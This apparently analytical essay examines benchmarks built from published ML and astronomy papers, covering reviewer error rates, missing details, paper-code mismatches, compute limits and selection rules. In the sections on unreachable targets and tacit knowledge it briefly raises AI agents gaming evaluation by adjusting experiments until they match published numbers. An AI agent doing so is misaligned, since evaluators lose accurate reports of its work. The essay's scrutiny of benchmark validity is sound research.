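ICML asks reviewers to verify proofs and to check that the claims follow from the experiments. The instructions for its main review form don't include running any code, and reviewers can say in the confidence rating that they didn't carefully check the details. ICML could hardly ask for more, because reviewers in 2026 had four weeks for all their assigned papers, and the experts in the PaperBench study matched only 8.9% of the result requirements after 48 hours on a single paper. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment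 from its description, but they have little chance of catching a bug that the paper doesn't mention.

Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the paper itself. In the 2021 experiment, four papers that one committee had accepted, including a spotlight, were kept out of the conference because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. In a normal year, with only one committee, about two of the four would probably have got in. Four is 1% of the 401 acceptances, but the count leaves out any flaw that both committees missed. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the conflicting decisions, some described incorrect proofs or flawed methods that only one committee had noticed.

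Published results cannot always be reproduced. Raff, cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%). In the ICML 2026 challenge, participants falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers they tried. Neither figure shows whether peer review selects for reproducible papers, because that would require a comparison with papers that reviewers rejected.

Jung and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high for ICLR papers that provided code or data as for those that didn't. This doesn't directly show whether the papers' results are right, but agents do better with released code, so it suggests that accepted papers are easier to reproduce than rejected ones.

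*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) scores journal and conference papers in one specialised field on 27 questions about reproducibility. Of the journal papers, 20 fell in the top third and seven in the bottom third, compared with 14 and 23 of the conference papers. The researchers conjecture that longer page limits and repeated rounds of review help journal papers. They may be right, but journals may also attract different kinds of researchers. A well-documented experiment can also score highly and still give a wrong answer.

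None of these studies reran experiments from both accepted and rejected papers and compared the results, so whether accepted papers are more likely to be correct is still largely a matter of judgement.

### Better than a random preprint

Peer review is still useful to builders because reviewers reject many papers that deserve it. In 2021, both committees rejected the same 462 of the 882 papers. The worst papers may also be fairly easy to spot. *PaperScorer* (2026) tests language models that predict acceptance from a paper's text alone. Leading general-purpose models reliably identified only the papers with the lowest ratings, and every model was close to chance on those with middling ratings.

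Even a mediocre filter can help. Suppose that one submission in five has a serious flaw, and that reviewers accept 30% of the sound papers and 15% of the flawed ones. The share of accepted papers with a serious flaw is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.15}{0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.30} \approx 0.11$$

or 11%, a bit more than half the original 20%. The real rates could be quite different, but reviewers don't have to catch most errors to make accepted papers a better source of tasks than papers nobody has vetted. They also ask for missing details and comparisons, and this can improve a paper that was sound to begin with.

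Resubmission weakens the filter because rejected papers can be submitted elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. If a paper has a 50% chance at each of three independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of getting in somewhere. A weaker paper with a 15% chance at each attempt has a 39% chance overall, so the stronger paper's advantage shrinks from more than threefold to a little over twofold. ICML warned in 2026 that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope that some will be accepted by chance. However, many resubmitted papers will have improved since they were rejected.

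### Targets that no agent can reach

In RECLAIM, papers whose published numbers are wrong limit the score an agent can reach by honest work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the 100 results. If 20 of the results were impossible to reproduce honestly, it would have succeeded on 27 of the 80 possible ones, or 34%. The number of impossible results is unknown because nobody reproduced the 100 results by hand.

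Errors in the papers matter little when comparing weak agents, because the bad targets hold all of them back equally. They will matter more as agents improve and these errors cause a larger share of the remaining failures. An agent that reaches a target that a correct replication can't reach must have made a mistake that happened to give the published number, or adjusted the experiment until it did. Unless the judge noticed, that agent would score higher than a better one that ran the experiment correctly.

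PaperBench is less affected, because an agent can earn most of the credit, which is for code and execution, even if the paper's numbers are wrong. Builders of tests like RECLAIM could have people rerun a sample of the targets that every agent misses. This would be expensive, but much cheaper than checking all of them, and it would show roughly how far below 100% the highest achievable score is.

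## What do page limits leave out of the task, and who fills the gap?

An agent rebuilding a paper's method must rely on what the authors wrote down. Conferences limit the length of that description, and authors leave out details for other reasons too. Benchmark builders can let the agent work out the missing details, as Salunkhe and colleagues do, or get them from the paper's authors, as Starace and colleagues do.

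### Eight or nine pages and an appendix

PaperBench's papers come from ICML 2024, which allowed eight pages of main text. References and appendices could be any length and were published with the paper. ICML kept the eight-page limit in 2026, automatically rejecting longer submissions, and let authors upload code and data as extra files. Accepted papers get one more page in the final version. RECLAIM's papers come from NeurIPS 2025, which allowed nine pages, and the limit was the same for 2026. Figures count towards the nine pages, but references and technical appendices don't.

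NeurIPS authors must also complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and the work's effects on society. The checklist doesn't count toward the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS rejects papers without review if it is missing. It can help authors remember to describe their experiments, but not to work out which settings an outsider would get wrong.

So neither conference prevents authors from describing everything. The limit may still do some harm by pushing details into the appendix, which ICML reviewers were free to ignore in 2025. Authors therefore have good reason to devote the main text to persuading reviewers, and less reason to make sure the appendix is complete.

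### 255 papers rebuilt by hand

The largest study of which papers people can replicate was done before agents could do this work. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to replicate 255 papers published from 1984 onwards. He didn't look at the authors' code, so Salunkhe and colleagues describe the study correctly, but Siegel and colleagues don't.

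Raff counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For comparisons between methods, he wanted at least 90% of the new method's rankings to agree with the paper. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, twice RECLAIM's usual margin. He replicated 162 papers, 64% of those he attempted.

He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones were related to success. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

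| Feature | Papers he replicated more often | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Those he had to read fewer times | < 0.0001 |
| Theory or experiment | Those with a practical side | < 0.0001 |
| Authors' replies | Those whose authors answered his emails | < 0.0001 |
| Training settings | Those that gave the settings | < 0.0001 |
| Difficulty of the algorithm | Those needing less code | < 0.0001 |
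| Computing power needed | Varied with the type of hardware | < 0.0001 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | Those with a detailed outline, or none | 0.0002 |
| Topic | Varied, with deep learning doing well | 0.0007 |
| Equations per page | Those with fewer | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | Those with more | 0.010 |
| Released code | No clear difference | 0.213 |
| Appendix | No clear difference | 0.330 |
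| Number of pages | No clear difference | 0.364 |

With 26 tests, one or two would typically fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The results for equations and tables would not remain significant after the standard correction for multiple tests, but the other eight results would.

Raff's readability result is partly circular. He measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a full implementation, so a paper that was hard to replicate was likely to score poorly for that reason alone.

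The same problem affects his evidence on page limits. The least readable papers were between 3.2 and 5.7 pages shorter than the others, not counting appendices, and Raff suspects that details were cut to fit page limits. He may be right, but length had no clear relationship with success. Having an appendix didn't help with readability or success either. Raff concludes that appendices aren't enough to get around page limits, but it could equally be that many authors use them for proofs and extra results, which don't help anyone write the program.

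Raff did not do noticeably better on papers with released code, which he didn't open, although his data can't rule out a modest difference. If agents in RECLAIM do better with released code largely because careful authors release it, rather than because of the code itself, Raff should have done noticeably better on those papers too.

Emailing authors seems to have helped a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He replicated 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply (85%), but only one of the other 24. He contacted nobody about the remaining 205 papers and replicated 139 of them (68%). He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, so the replies seem to have made difficult papers fairly easy to replicate. Some of the difference between papers with and without replies may arise because authors who answer email also write clearer papers, or because, as Raff points out, a reply motivated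 him to keep trying.

The 64% is a poor baseline for agents. One person attempted all the replications, and the longest took him four and a half years. Some of the papers describe well-known algorithms that others had already replicated, and he could consult lecture notes on them. He also left out any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding, which probably removed some failures. However, he calls the rate a lower bound in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, because specialists might succeed where he failed.

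Raff didn't record why each attempt failed. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the reader had to derive, and missing settings that looked minor but changed the result. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

### Details nobody thought to write down

Many of the omitted details would have taken hardly any space. An author can report in one sentence how long an experiment took and on what hardware. Yet Salunkhe and colleagues could take only 20 of their 100 compute estimates directly from the paper, and had to work out the other 80. Some authors may have reported a total for all their experiments instead of a figure for the one the builders had chosen. But habit is a better explanation than the page limit, which can hardly be the main reason because these authors had unlimited appendices and a checklist.

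Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, attribute the gaps to tacit knowledge, meaning things that researchers know but leave unstated. They define it for a given agent $A$ as

$$K = \{\phi \mid R_0 \nvdash_A \phi,\; R_3 \vdash_A \phi\}$$

where each $\phi$ is a decision needed to rebuild the paper's code. $R_0$ is the paper alone, and $R_3$ is everything the agent could draw on. The definition picks out the decisions that the agent can't get right from the paper but can get right with all the other material.

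They divide these decisions into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins, according to what the agent needs:

- Relational knowledge comes from earlier work. Authors may not explain a component they took from another paper, but the agent can find it in that paper's code.
- Somatic knowledge comes from experience. An agent may have to run the program and look at the training log to see that something is wrong.
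- Collective knowledge is what a whole field does as a matter of course, such as a standard way of preparing data. The agent has to compare many programs to notice it.

A longer page limit would help most with the first kind. Authors may not be able to put the second into words, and they may not realize that the third needs explaining.

The definition also makes tacit knowledge depend on the reader. A better agent can settle more decisions from the same paper, so fewer decisions count as tacit. The question of whether a paper "contains enough detail" therefore has no fixed answer.

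Li and colleagues built a system that tries to recover all three kinds. On 40 recent papers, its programs performed within about 10% of the official ones on average. This is encouraging, but the system can compare its results with the published ones while it corrects its program. Some of its success may come from adjusting the program until the results match, which doesn't require finding out what the authors did.

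### When the paper and the code disagree

A paper can also give specific details of its experiment that are wrong. For seven of RECLAIM's papers, the released settings contradict the text. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 mismatches between papers and their code, from 72 papers. One paper describes scaling and shifting a network's signals by two learned quantities, but its code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, so anyone who followed the paper would build a different model.

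They count only mismatches that change the method or the experiment, and exclude ordinary bugs and default settings that the user can change to match the paper. About half of the 92 come from users' complaints on GitHub. The rest come from replication reports, many written for the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023), in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, describe the challenge as a yearly event in which volunteers, mostly students on machine learning courses, test papers from leading conferences.

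The percentages that Baumgärtner and Gurevych report imply these counts:

| Type of mismatch | From GitHub | From replication reports |
|---|---|---|
| The code does something different from the paper | 30 | 21 |
| The code has an important step that the paper omits | 4 | 25 |
| The paper describes a step that the code lacks | 8 | 4 |

Omissions from the paper make up half of the mismatches in the replication reports but only a tenth of those on GitHub. People who try to replicate a result probably have more reason to notice a missing step, because they can't reproduce the result without it.

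These omissions are also the hardest for language models to detect. Given both the paper and the code, the best of 22 models detected 46.7% of the 92 mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that omissions are harder because code always contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to pick out the ones that matter, whereas checking the code for everything in the paper is fairly easy. An agent without the code can't compare it with the paper at all.

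The 92 cases don't show how common mismatches are. In 20 papers from the dataset, the researchers counted 129 mismatches, or more than six per paper. This total includes the known mismatches and others that models found and the researchers confirmed. Because these papers came from the dataset, they may have more mismatches than average, but the count suggests that people report only a small share of the mismatches that exist.

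The causes they list include papers whose author didn't write the code, late changes that never reached the manuscript, and descriptions simplified for readability, the only one of the three that has much to do with length.

Mismatches between a paper and its code don't hurt an agent in CORE-Bench, where the right answer is whatever the code produces. In PaperBench, and on RECLAIM's papers without code, an agent can follow the paper exactly and still miss a reported number because the code that produced it did something different from what the paper describes.

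### Twelve analyses of the same stars

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study of astronomy articles, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how much a few unstated choices can change a result. They had agents reproduce a 2022 article from *The Astrophysical Journal* about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The articles in the study came from journals, so the ICML and NeurIPS page limits did not apply to them.

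Every run confirmed the article's main finding, that stars containing few heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre. But the agents couldn't match the published figure for how widely these stars are spread, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the article didn't settle: which stars to include, whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small error in the distance measurements. With three options for the first and two for each of the others, there were

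$$3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

possible analyses. They fixed all twelve in advance and ran them on the same data. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or from 20% below the published figure to 31% above it. Only one analysis gave about 2.70.

The distance correction looks tiny. Astronomers infer a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is roughly one divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 would be 8 kiloparsecs away, about as far as the galaxy's centre. Adding the correction of 0.02 moves it to

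$$\frac{1}{0.125 + 0.02} \approx 6.9$$

kiloparsecs. The article did mention the correction, but not as a step in the calculation of the spread. The agents read the value and didn't realise that it mattered there until the twelve results showed its effect. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once.

The one match is weak evidence that the original researchers made those three choices. Twelve results spread over 1.37 kiloparsecs are about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart on average, so one of them would probably fall close to almost any published value in that range. Wang and colleagues also warn that matching a number doesn't show that an agent has recovered the reasoning behind it.

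They also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left unspecified at least one choice needed to get from the public data to the published number. This test is strict, since it counts choices that barely affect the result. The sample is small and wasn't random, and the preprint doesn't yet name the models or give the number of runs. The result can't be used to estimate how many machine learning papers have the same problem, but it does suggest that the problem isn't limited to short conference papers.

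### How PaperBench asks the authors

Starace and colleagues chose only papers that seemed to contain enough detail to replicate, but they still found gaps. One author from each paper helped them fill these gaps under a formal agreement.

Most of the questions came up while the builders were writing the rubric. A judge has to be able to pass or fail every leaf, so where the paper was vague, the builders had to ask the author exactly what the agent should have done. They put the answers, often gathered over several rounds, into the addendum. Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval.

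Suppose that a paper doesn't give the learning rate for one of its experiments. The builders have three ways to deal with this:

- They can put the learning rate in the addendum, which both the agent and the judge see. An agent that then uses the wrong value has made a mistake.
- They can put it in a second addendum that only the judge sees. Starace and colleagues wrote these where the judge needed reference information to grade accurately. The agent still has to choose a learning rate, and the judge can tell whether the choice was sensible.
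- They can declare the experiment out of scope in the addendum, so that the agent doesn't waste time on it. This may be the only fair option if the author no longer knows the value.

Having an author check the rubric also protects agents that read an ambiguous sentence correctly but differently from the engineers. However, it relies on one person's knowledge of the work, and that person may not have written the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list this as one cause of mismatches.

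The addendum may also reveal a little about the grading. The hidden rubric likely tests the details in the addendum, and the agent can learn from the notes on scope what it can safely skip.

### What the agent no longer has to decide

Clarification makes an agent's failures easier to interpret, but it takes away some of the work. In the astronomy article, an agent that chose at random among the twelve analyses would have a one in twelve chance of finding the matching one. Its chance would rise to one in six with an addendum specifying that the distance correction should be applied, and to one in three if the addendum also specified which part of the sky to use. With all three choices settled, the agent could fail only by doing the analysis badly, but it would no longer have to work out that the correction mattered.

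How much is lost when an addendum fills a gap depends on the choice it settles. If two ways of selecting stars are equally sound, guessing which one a 2022 paper used isn't much of a research skill, so settling it does little harm. But researchers need to recognise when a small correction changes the answer, and an addendum that supplies the correction stops the task from testing that. An addendum can't easily settle only the first kind of choice and leave the second to the agent, because the author may not know which details a newcomer would find obvious.

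It's also realistic to give an agent the authors' help, since Raff and many other researchers have asked for it. But Raff got replies about only 26 of the 50 papers he asked about, and he had to work out what to ask. PaperBench's agents get the authors' answers at the start, without having to ask.

Salunkhe and colleagues, by contrast, gave agents no clarifications from the authors. Agents therefore have to work out more for themselves, but this is part of the reason nobody can tell how many of the 76 near misses were the agents' fault. The team decided against having people reproduce all the papers to find out, partly because it would be hard to confirm with every paper's authors what they had intended. Their approach also takes much less time than discussing each of 100 papers with an author for several weeks, which would be hard to repeat every year.

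Running the same agents on PaperBench with and without the addendum would show how much the clarifications help. Builders could also withhold the addendum and let the agent ask for details, with a language model answering from the author's notes. Asking about the right detail would show that the agent had identified what was missing. The language model would have to answer only what the agent asked, because extra hints would again fill gaps the agent hadn't noticed.

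## How do compute budgets limit what the tasks can contain?

Even a fully described experiment can't become a replication task if nobody can afford to run it. The original researchers needed enough computing power to do the experiment, and the benchmark's builders then have to pay for each agent's attempt to repeat it.

### What authors could afford

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time. The better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. Most (85%) had no budget for renting extra processors from a cloud company, which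 over five years costs more than three times as much as buying them.

These figures are rough. The researchers found their respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, about 60% were PhD students, and people short of hardware may be keener to answer such a survey. Hardware also differed enormously between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four processors in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected a national programme with 10,000 H100s. Academic hardware has probably improved since 2024, and companies submit conference papers too.

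Still, the survey helps explain what many papers are about. Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their processors for jobs such as running models, training small ones, or fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further). Only 17% did any pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and the models they pre-trained had fewer than a billion parameters.

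Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long pre-training some well-known models would take on this kind of hardware. They timed a few training steps with the fastest settings they could find, then extrapolated. The table gives some of their estimates for language models, in days.

| Model | Parameters | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
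| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |
| RoBERTa | 350 million | 100 | 23 |

Companies already had far more computing hardware than academic researchers in 2019, when Facebook released RoBERTa. Facebook trained the model on about 1,000 processors for a day. A researcher with four A100s, a later type of processor, would need more than three months to train it.

Choosing training settings skillfully can partly make up for limited compute. It cuts the time to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia on four A100s from 41 days with default settings to 18. But 18 days is still a long time to occupy a shared cluster for one result, and a paper that compares two training methods needs at least two runs.

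Khandelwal and colleagues argue that many groups therefore skip controlled experiments on pre-training. Their example is CLIP, the image and text model that SharpZO adapts. Researchers at first credited much of CLIP's success to its training objective, and more careful comparisons showed only about three years later that they had given the objective too much credit. A benchmark made from conference papers has the same gaps, because it can't include experiments that nobody could afford to run.

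### What the benchmarks allow

In PaperBench's tests, the limit was the 12-hour rerun on one A10 processor. That was long enough for every script in 2025, though Starace and colleagues expect that future agents may need more. Pre-training the 160-million-parameter Pythia would take 41 days on one RTX 3090, a desktop card with as much memory as an A10, so 12 hours would cover about 1% of the training. An experiment that has to run on several machines couldn't produce its results in this rerun.

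RECLAIM's limit is higher, at 96 H100-hours per paper. That equals four days on one H100, or $192 at the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use. The same Pythia model would still take too long, at seven days on one H100.

The compute limit changed little about which papers ended up in RECLAIM, because most papers already needed little compute. Among the 620 papers that qualified for selection, the median match target needs only 3.95 H100-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues then chose papers across several ranges of compute, so the 200 they audited had a median of 14.78 H100-hours, almost four times as high. When they later applied the limit, they had to replace only three papers in the benchmark with ones that needed less compute.

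The builders' other rule is that the match target must be the experiment that needs the least compute among those supporting the paper's main claim. This rule probably does more to keep large experiments out. It makes sense for a benchmark, since the agent still has to use the paper's method and the builders have enough compute for many more papers. But a small experiment may show the method's effect only faintly.

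This happened with a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the layers of a language model. The target is the perplexity of a model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the paper reports 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first fixed a bug that had stopped the released code from applying the change, then trained both versions and got 24.93 and 25.07. The judge accepted this as a reproduction because 24.93 is within 5% of 25.76. But the benefit of the change had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14, and a difference that small could easily be chance, since the agent trained each version only once.

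The paper's figure without LayerNorm Scaling, 26.73, is also within 5% of the target. An agent could therefore land in the accepted range whether or not LayerNorm Scaling does anything, and the judge could tell which version it had trained only by reading the code and logs. A company would also want to know whether the benefit holds in a much larger model, which no result at this size can show.

### How far this is from the largest training runs

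A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. Real training never reaches the maximum, so suppose that it achieves 40%. Then 96 H100-hours provide

$$96 \times 3600 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing goes into training AI models, put xAI's Grok 4 at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That was the largest estimate it had published as of September 2025, and it is more than three million times larger than RECLAIM's limit.

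The 40% is an assumption, but changing it barely affects the conclusion. At full speed the ratio would be about 1.5 million. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training with default settings took about six times as long as the processors' specifications suggest, and at that speed the ratio would be nearly nine million. Even all 100 of RECLAIM's targets together need only about 1,154 H100-hours by the builders' estimates, and Grok 4 took around 300,000 times as much compute.

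This compares a benchmark task with the final training of one very large model, but most experiments inside a company are far smaller. Researchers presumably try out ideas on small models before a big run, and some of those trials might fit into 96 H100-hours. A ratio in the millions therefore overstates the difference in size between the tasks and most company research. But some kinds of work rarely come up in small experiments, so adding more small tasks to a benchmark would hardly cover them.

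When a compute budget allows only one or two processors, a task can include little of the work of coordinating many machines. Khandelwal and colleagues found no way to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on a single processor, even one with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split among several. Standard software does most of this splitting within one machine. Across thousands of machines, engineers have to decide how to divide the model and the data so that processors don't spend their time waiting for each other, and a bad division can waste much of a very expensive cluster.

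Hardware failures are also a problem mainly at large scale. Suppose that a processor breaks down once every five years on average. The chance of a breakdown during a 96-hour task on one processor is then about 0.2%, so an agent can ignore the possibility with almost no risk to the task. With 10,000 processors, one would fail about every four and a half hours, and engineers would need to save the model's state regularly, notice failures quickly and restart without losing much work. The five-year figure is only illustrative, but whatever the true figure is, the number of failures rises in proportion to the number of processors.

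Large runs also depend on predictions that small tasks can't test. Researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors, and use it to predict how well a large one will do. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $C$ is the number of training operations, $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Going from $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations multiplies the removable part of the error by about 0.47 if $b$ is 0.05, but by about 0.40 if $b$ is 0.06. The two curves may be hard to tell apart over the range of the small models. An agent could fit such a curve within RECLAIM's limit, but nobody could check its prediction at the size where it matters.

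Finally, an agent in a small task can usually try again. If it picks a bad learning rate for an hour-long experiment, it loses an hour. A team about to start a run lasting months has to choose its data, model design and settings with incomplete evidence, and may not have the budget for a second attempt. Deciding when the evidence is good enough to commit is a skill that an agent has little reason to show in a small task.

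### Most of the allowance goes unused

Compute budgets limit what a benchmark can contain, but today's agents mostly don't need more computing power for the tasks that RECLAIM does contain. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each attempt 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on how much compute they estimated the experiment would need. The table shows their estimates for individual papers and the compute the four agents used, averaged over all attempts.

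| Allowance (H100-hours) | Papers | Estimated need | Spent per attempt | Share of allowance spent | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 34.7% | 4.80 |
| 32 | 29 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 25.5% | 3.55 |
| 96 | 12 | 53.9 | 6.0 | 6.2% | 2.54 |

On the papers that needed the least compute, agents used about twice what the experiment should have needed, which leaves room for failed attempts and repeats. On the papers that needed the most, they used about a ninth of what the experiment should have needed, and fewer hours per attempt than on the middle group. Actual use was lower than these figures, because they also count the time an agent holds a processor while thinking about what to do next.

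Only one of the 48 attempts in the group requiring the most compute reproduced its target, compared with 72 of the other 352. This is partly because none of the group's 12 papers has released weights, and eight have no released code either. But if agents had done as well on these papers as they did on others with the same kinds of release, they would have succeeded about eight times. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that papers requiring more compute are also more complicated, since they more often require a full training run rather than just a test of a finished model.

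One attempt in this group came closer than most to doing the whole experiment. The paper proposes a way to train models that use only some of their parts for each input, and the builders estimated that its target would take about 36 H100-hours. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compiled the software from source and replaced a component that didn't suit the cluster. The replacement gave invalid results until the agent found that one of its settings was reversed. The agent then trained the new method, but a time limit it had set itself cut off the baseline run after 205 steps, so it had no fair comparison. When it reported that it hadn't reproduced the result, it had used 37.2 of its 96 hours and had enough left to run the baseline again.

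A larger compute allowance would hardly have helped in such cases. Agents also face limits besides compute. Each attempt can use up to 300 rounds of tool use, and it ends early if its record grows too long for the model to handle. An agent that uses most of its rounds installing software may never get to a long training run.

An unused allowance doesn't quite prove that the limit had no effect, though, because the agents could take the limit into account when planning. MiniMax-M2.7, working on a paper about fairness in image generation, wrote "I need to be efficient here" with more than five of its eight H100-hours left. This may have referred to its rounds rather than its processor time, but an agent trying to avoid running out could well choose a smaller experiment than its allowance permits. Running the same agents on the same papers with twice the allowance would show whether this happens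 often.

### When time does run out

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 tasks made from papers in Nature-family journals, on subjects such as protein biology and molecular design. In the main test, the agent receives the data and the problem but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the published result. Every agent has four hours. It gets one desktop graphics card on 70 of the tasks, a more powerful processor on 17, and no graphics card on three.

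The team examined 900 attempts by ten agents, of which 67.8% fell short or had no valid score. They attributed 45.1% of these failures to a wrong choice of method and 24.4% to insufficient budget or time. A shortage of computing or time was therefore the main cause of failure in about 17% of all attempts, far more than one would expect from RECLAIM.

The most important difference is in how the builders set the limits. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated the cost of each experiment and gave the agent more than that, while Wang, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone four hours whatever the task required. By its builders' estimates, 46 of RECLAIM's 100 targets need more than four H100-hours. If a similar rule gave the same agents one H100 for four hours, they would seem short of computing power on those targets, because they couldn't finish them even if they started at once and made no mistakes.

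The time limits also count different activities. In NatureBench, the four hours include reading, writing code and waiting for the model to reply, and the clock stops only while the testers' software scores a submission. In RECLAIM, an agent can spend a day fixing code without using any of its allowance, as long as it isn't holding a processor.

The two benchmarks also set different goals. A NatureBench agent can submit as often as it likes and sees its score each time, so it can nearly always use more time to improve. GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions on one task about predicting the functions of DNA sequences, and its best was the 220th. RECLAIM's agents get no score until the end, and many stop when they wrongly believe they have finished or can't go further. The two teams also tested mostly different models, and better agents may be more likely to get an experiment running and then find that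 it takes too long.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also tried something closer to replication. While checking their tasks, they gave two agents the original papers and told them to follow the authors' methods faithfully. One might expect this to help, but both agents did worse than when they had to choose a method themselves:

| Agent | Own choice of method | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
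| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 of 90 | 21 of 90 |

(An attempt counts here if it comes within 5% of the published result or beats it.)

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to replicate the original method, it ended with no result on 29 tasks, compared with one when it could choose its own. The team attributes the drop mainly to heavier training and more complicated software, and lists too little compute or time among the leading causes of failure. An agent that chooses its own method can pick one that fits into four hours, while a faithful replication has to repeat work that the authors may have had weeks to do.

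RECLAIM's unspent hours therefore don't show that replication needs little computing power, because its builders had already removed the experiments that needed too much and chosen the least demanding version of the rest. Agents leave hours unused when they fail for other reasons, but they will need those hours once they stop making those mistakes. Their failures may then be due to the builders' budget as well as their own ability, unless the budget covers the whole experiment and a few false starts.

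## Which accepted papers do benchmark builders discard?

Builders leave out accepted papers for many reasons besides compute. Some papers contain no experiment, some depend on a commercial model that its owner may withdraw, and some have authors who probably won't help. These practical exclusions also change the kinds of research on which agents are tested.

### PaperBench's eight rules

Starace and colleagues wanted papers representative of current AI research. They started with the 335 spotlights and orals from ICML 2024 and applied eight rules, in this order:

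1. **Affiliation.** They dropped a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial labs or certain countries (they don't name the countries). They needed an author's help with each rubric. The rule removes most papers written mainly inside companies.
2. **Experiments.** At least one contribution had to rest on a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to replicate. This removes pure theory and position papers.
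3. **Hardware.** They dropped papers that spread training over several machines, so that one machine is enough for any task. This removes most large-scale training.
4. **Closed models.** They dropped papers that depend on models such as GPT-4, Claude or PaLM. They give no reason, but a company can change or withdraw such a model at any time. The rule removes many studies of the most capable models.
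5. **Human data.** They dropped papers that require people to supply or label data, so that no attempt needs new participants. This removes user studies and work on gathering human feedback.
6. **Detail.** The paper had to describe its method well enough for someone to replicate it from scratch. This removes work that the authors only sketched.
7. **Software.** They dropped papers that mainly introduce a framework or library, because replicating one is a different kind of job. This removes a lot of infrastructure work.
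8. **Dependencies.** Anything else the experiment needs had to be easy to get and reasonably stable, unless an agent could replace it or do without it. This removes papers that modify a closed model or rely on an online service that keeps changing.

GPT-4o did the first round of filtering. The builders then picked papers at random from those it had passed and read them for problems it had missed. They would probably have caught a paper that GPT-4o wrongly let through, but not one it wrongly rejected. They don't report how often GPT-4o was wrong or how many papers each rule removed. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark made from conference papers, reports that language models can't reliably tell whether a paper's main results can be graded objectively, even with the full text.

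The rule on closed models can't have been absolute. One of the final 20 papers, *BBox-Adapter*, is about adapting "black-box" language models, whose inner workings the user can't see. The builders also gave agents credit to use OpenAI's models. The exception in the rule on dependencies may explain this, since it lets a paper stay if an open model could replace the closed one.

### Papers lost because of who wrote them

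The affiliation rule is the only one of the eight that doesn't depend on what a paper is about. If four people fine-tune a small open model on a single processor, their paper is discarded when three of them work at a company whose staff seem unlikely to collaborate, but could stay if only two do. SharpZO, with three of its six authors at Amazon, would have passed this rule.

It's hard to know how much the affiliation rule changed the mix of papers, because other rules would have removed many company papers anyway, such as those describing large training runs or experiments on the company's own closed models. Only the affiliation rule removed smaller company studies that use open models and run on one machine. Unfortunately, of the company papers, these would have suited the benchmark best.

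The rule also doesn't make PaperBench purely academic, since a paper could pass with just under three quarters of its authors in industry. Starace and colleagues don't list the affiliations of the 20 papers' authors, so their account doesn't show how many papers have an industry author.

The pool of papers shrank again because not every author agreed to help. The builders contacted 42 authors whose papers had passed every check, and 20 agreed to take part. The builders don't say why the other 22 didn't, but checking a rubric over several rounds is a lot to ask of someone who has moved on to other research.

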